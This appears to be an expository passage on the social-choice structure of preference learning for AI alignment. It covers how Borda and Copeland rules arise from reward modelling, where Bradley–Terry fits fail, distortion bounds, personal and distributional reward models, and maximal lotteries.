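The Borda count also gives people a reason to answer falsely. If more than a third of the majority claimed to prefer the very slow run to the slow one, the slow run's count would fall below 60% and the majority would get the fast run it prefers. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is to follow one person chosen at random, which ignores everyone else.

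A routine step in preparing the data can change the voting rule. Many developers reduce the answers for each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority. The robot would then choose the fast run, even though the same answers led it to choose the slow run without this step.

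### When no single score fits

The fitted rewards in the table predict that the fast run will beat the slow one 42% of the time, but it wins 60%. No choice of rewards would reproduce all three win rates. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains that this happens because ten options have 45 win rates, one for each pair, while their scores supply only nine free numbers. Shirali and colleagues show that a group's pooled choices can violate the Bradley–Terry formula even if each person's choices follow it exactly.

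Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what fitting a score to comparisons recovers in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* A score fits exactly only if each option can be given a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B are h(A)/h(B) for every pair. Otherwise, the fit finds the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. Distance here is KL divergence, the average information lost by using a predicted rate in place of the true one, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it.

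When people disagree, the result depends on which pairs they compare most, as in Xing's example with three runs. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equal groups disagree about two responses. Raising a third response's share of the sampled options from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even with unlimited answers.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that describing the options in more detail can expose contradictions instead of solving the problem. In the paper's example, two thirds of people prefer response 1 to response 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Three equal groups with consistent but different rankings would produce this cycle. For instance, response 1 might be brief, response 2 friendly, and response 3 both.

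- A model that records only brevity cannot tell responses 1 and 3 apart. It gives them the same reward and predicts an even split between them.
- A model that records both features can tell all three apart. But the leads around the loop add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, so the answers fail the cycle test and no set of rewards fits them.

In both cases, the model's best prediction is an even split for every pair, which gives a loss of 0.08 bits per comparison. The richer description changes only the source of the loss, from missing information to contradiction.

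Dong and colleagues prove that the loss divides exactly into a part from missing information and a part from contradiction. On made-up data and on people's preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, describing the options in more detail reduced the first part and increased the second. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, a model need not use the extra detail it is given, so its best possible total should not be higher. The intermediate minimum probably reflects how the rewards were fitted, and is weak evidence for describing options in less detail.

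A reward model that is too simple can also do harm. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that, if the reward must be a weighted sum of fixed features, a reward fitted to pooled answers can rank one response above another even when everyone prefers the second.

### How much average value can pooling lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by dividing the best available average value by the average value achieved, the same ratio Zhao and colleagues used. They call the worst case of this ratio "distortion". In the opening example with error-free answers, choosing the fast run gives a ratio of 4/0.6, or about 6.7.

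They assume that each person's values lie between 0 and 1, that each person follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β, and that the team can collect unlimited answers from randomly chosen people. If each person answers only one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a ratio below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

For pooled reward models, the ratio is at most the square of this number.

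| β | How often a person picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest ratio any method can guarantee | Upper limit for a pooled reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 | 4.30 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as people become more consistent, because they make fewer of the mistakes that reveal how strong their preferences are. When β, which measures this consistency, is large, the pooled model's worst-case ratio is at least about β, roughly twice the lowest ratio that any method can guarantee.

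The proof of the lower limit uses a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose β is 10, and 4.8% of people value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values the special option at 0 and the others at 0.01. Every comparison splits evenly, so no method can pick out the special option from single answers. Yet its average value is 0.048, five times the others' average of 0.0095. The minority's preference is a hundred times as strong as everyone else's, but that can only raise their chance of choosing the special option from 50% to 100%.

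Pooling can do much worse when developers also limit how far a language model may move from its original behaviour, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which people mostly compare two options with a popular third one that the original model almost never produces. The reward model mainly fits the comparisons with the popular option and can misrank the other two, even though the trained model has to choose between those two. The ratio can then grow exponentially with β. If the team also selects the options in each pair in a correlated way, the ratio can be arbitrarily large at any β.

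These are again worst cases, this time for a single prompt. Someone who prefers majority rule would not count the whole gap as a loss.

Shirali and colleagues looked for real examples in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. They treated each answer as an option and estimated its value to Republicans, Democrats and others. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average value. The two rules can therefore pick different options on realistic numbers, but the survey does not show that anyone would be badly served, because people were predicting their own behaviour rather than choosing an answer for everyone.

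### Recording who answered

When a crowd splits evenly between two runs, everyone may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer one run and half the other. If each person answers only one question, the data look the same in both cases. If each person answers two similar questions, indifferent people will give matching answers about half the time, and people with strong preferences nearly always will. A team can check this only if it records which answers came from the same person.

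Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out the whole mix of preferences. A team could then aim for the average or any other goal. However, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that identifying types of people requires rankings of three or more responses. The first result depends on extra structure, such as rewards that are weighted sums of known features, so a team can't assume that two comparisons will be enough.

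Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average value without a record of who answered, even with unlimited data. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) claims to recover the direction of average value without identifying types of people. No method can do this for every population, so the paper's result depends on added assumptions that a team would have to check.

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to correct the usual formula for disagreement:

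P(A ≻ B) ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) × v

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry curve, σ″ is its second derivative, m is the average difference in reward between A and B, and v is the variance of that difference across people. Suppose half the people prefer A by 3 and half prefer B by 1, so m is 1 and v is 4. A wins 61% of comparisons. The formula predicts 73% without the correction and 55% with it. The correction halves the error but overshoots, because the approximation works best when disagreement is small.

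An exact method for finding the total difference in reward needs an answer from every type of person on every pair. If the types are equally common and follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds of everyone choosing A against everyone choosing B equal the sum of each type's difference in reward between A and B. For example, if one person prefers A by 1 and another prefers B by 3, they both choose A 3.5% of the time and both choose B 25.6% of the time. The log odds are 2 in favour of B, which matches the total difference of 3 − 1.

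But these two people agree only 29% of the time, and the method discards the rest. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly, without a reward model, cannot avoid this waste. If a training loss is consistent, meaning that it leads to the best policy given unlimited data, it can use only the pairs on which all types agree. With many types, hardly any data would be left, so consistency conflicts with sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few answers.

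### Separate and personal reward models

A team can avoid this conflict by training a reward model for each type of person and then averaging the models' outputs. This uses every answer, but it requires more training and storage, and the team has to know which type each person belongs to.

It can also keep the reward models separate and give each person the behaviour they prefer. In the opening example, the robot would go fast for the majority and slowly for the minority. The average value would be 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.6, which is higher than if it went at the same speed for everyone. This works for a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, but not for a robot in a crowded corridor, where a single run affects everyone. Shirali and colleagues add that one shared policy may be better where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preference.

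Personal models only work if the team knows which user gave each answer and has enough answers from each user. They also don't settle what to do when users' interests conflict. One proposal, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a single policy to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. This might protect the minority in the building, but the team would have to set a common zero point for the groups' rewards, because comparisons don't supply one.

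### Predicting the spread of answers

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of values for each response instead of a single number. One version learns an average and a spread, as does the model that Fang and colleagues anchored with fixed standards. Another learns a probability for each of several levels of value. The team can treat a wide spread as a warning that people's answers may depend on something missing from the model's input.

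They tested this on a dataset in which some people judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. The reward model's training data did not include which question each person had answered. In the version with an average and a spread, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in value for the helpfulness answers and 77% for the harmlessness answers, but only 53% for the two combined, a drop that revealed the mixture.

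The researchers then gave reward models pairs of responses, one safe and one harmful, to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

| Answers used for training | How the model scores a response | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | Single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | Single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
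| Both | Single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both | Average of the predicted range | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both | Bottom 1% of the predicted range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a range of scores for each response helped only when the researchers used the bottom of that range as the response's score. This gives great weight to whichever standard a response fails, which works well for catching harmful advice but would also let a few objectors block a useful response. The researchers tested which response the reward model scored higher, not how a chatbot trained on it would behave.

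The method works on anonymous answers, but it cannot show who disagrees or why. Shirali and colleagues prove that most practical methods cannot consistently estimate how much preferences vary between people from anonymous data. A model that estimates this spread must therefore rely partly on assumptions about its shape. A wide spread may come from two opposed groups or from a response that everyone finds hard to judge.

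### Choosing a voting rule openly

A team that has only anonymous comparisons can still choose its voting rule deliberately. One candidate is the maximal lottery, which picks an option at random using a set of probabilities that no other set would beat in a majority of comparisons on average. In the cycle of three responses, it picks each a third of the time. If one option beats every other, the lottery always picks it, so the delivery robot would choose the fast run.

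Nash learning from human feedback applies this idea to language models by training a policy against versions of itself, using predicted win rates instead of a reward. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest ratio any method can guarantee from single answers, and that limits on how far the model may move do not weaken this result. But it cannot recover the average value, because the answers leave it out. In the opening example, even with error-free answers, it would choose the run with the lower average.

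Exact copies of an option don't affect the result of the maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can. Near-copies can also change the rewards in an ordinary pooled model, which matters for language models because they produce many versions of the same answer. One proposed remedy for pooled models is to give less weight to responses that are similar to others, but someone must first define what counts as similar.

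A team can investigate whether an even split comes from two groups with opposed interests if it asks each person several questions and stores a pseudonymous identifier with each answer. A team that has only pooled answers can change the voting rule but cannot find out how much each group could lose.
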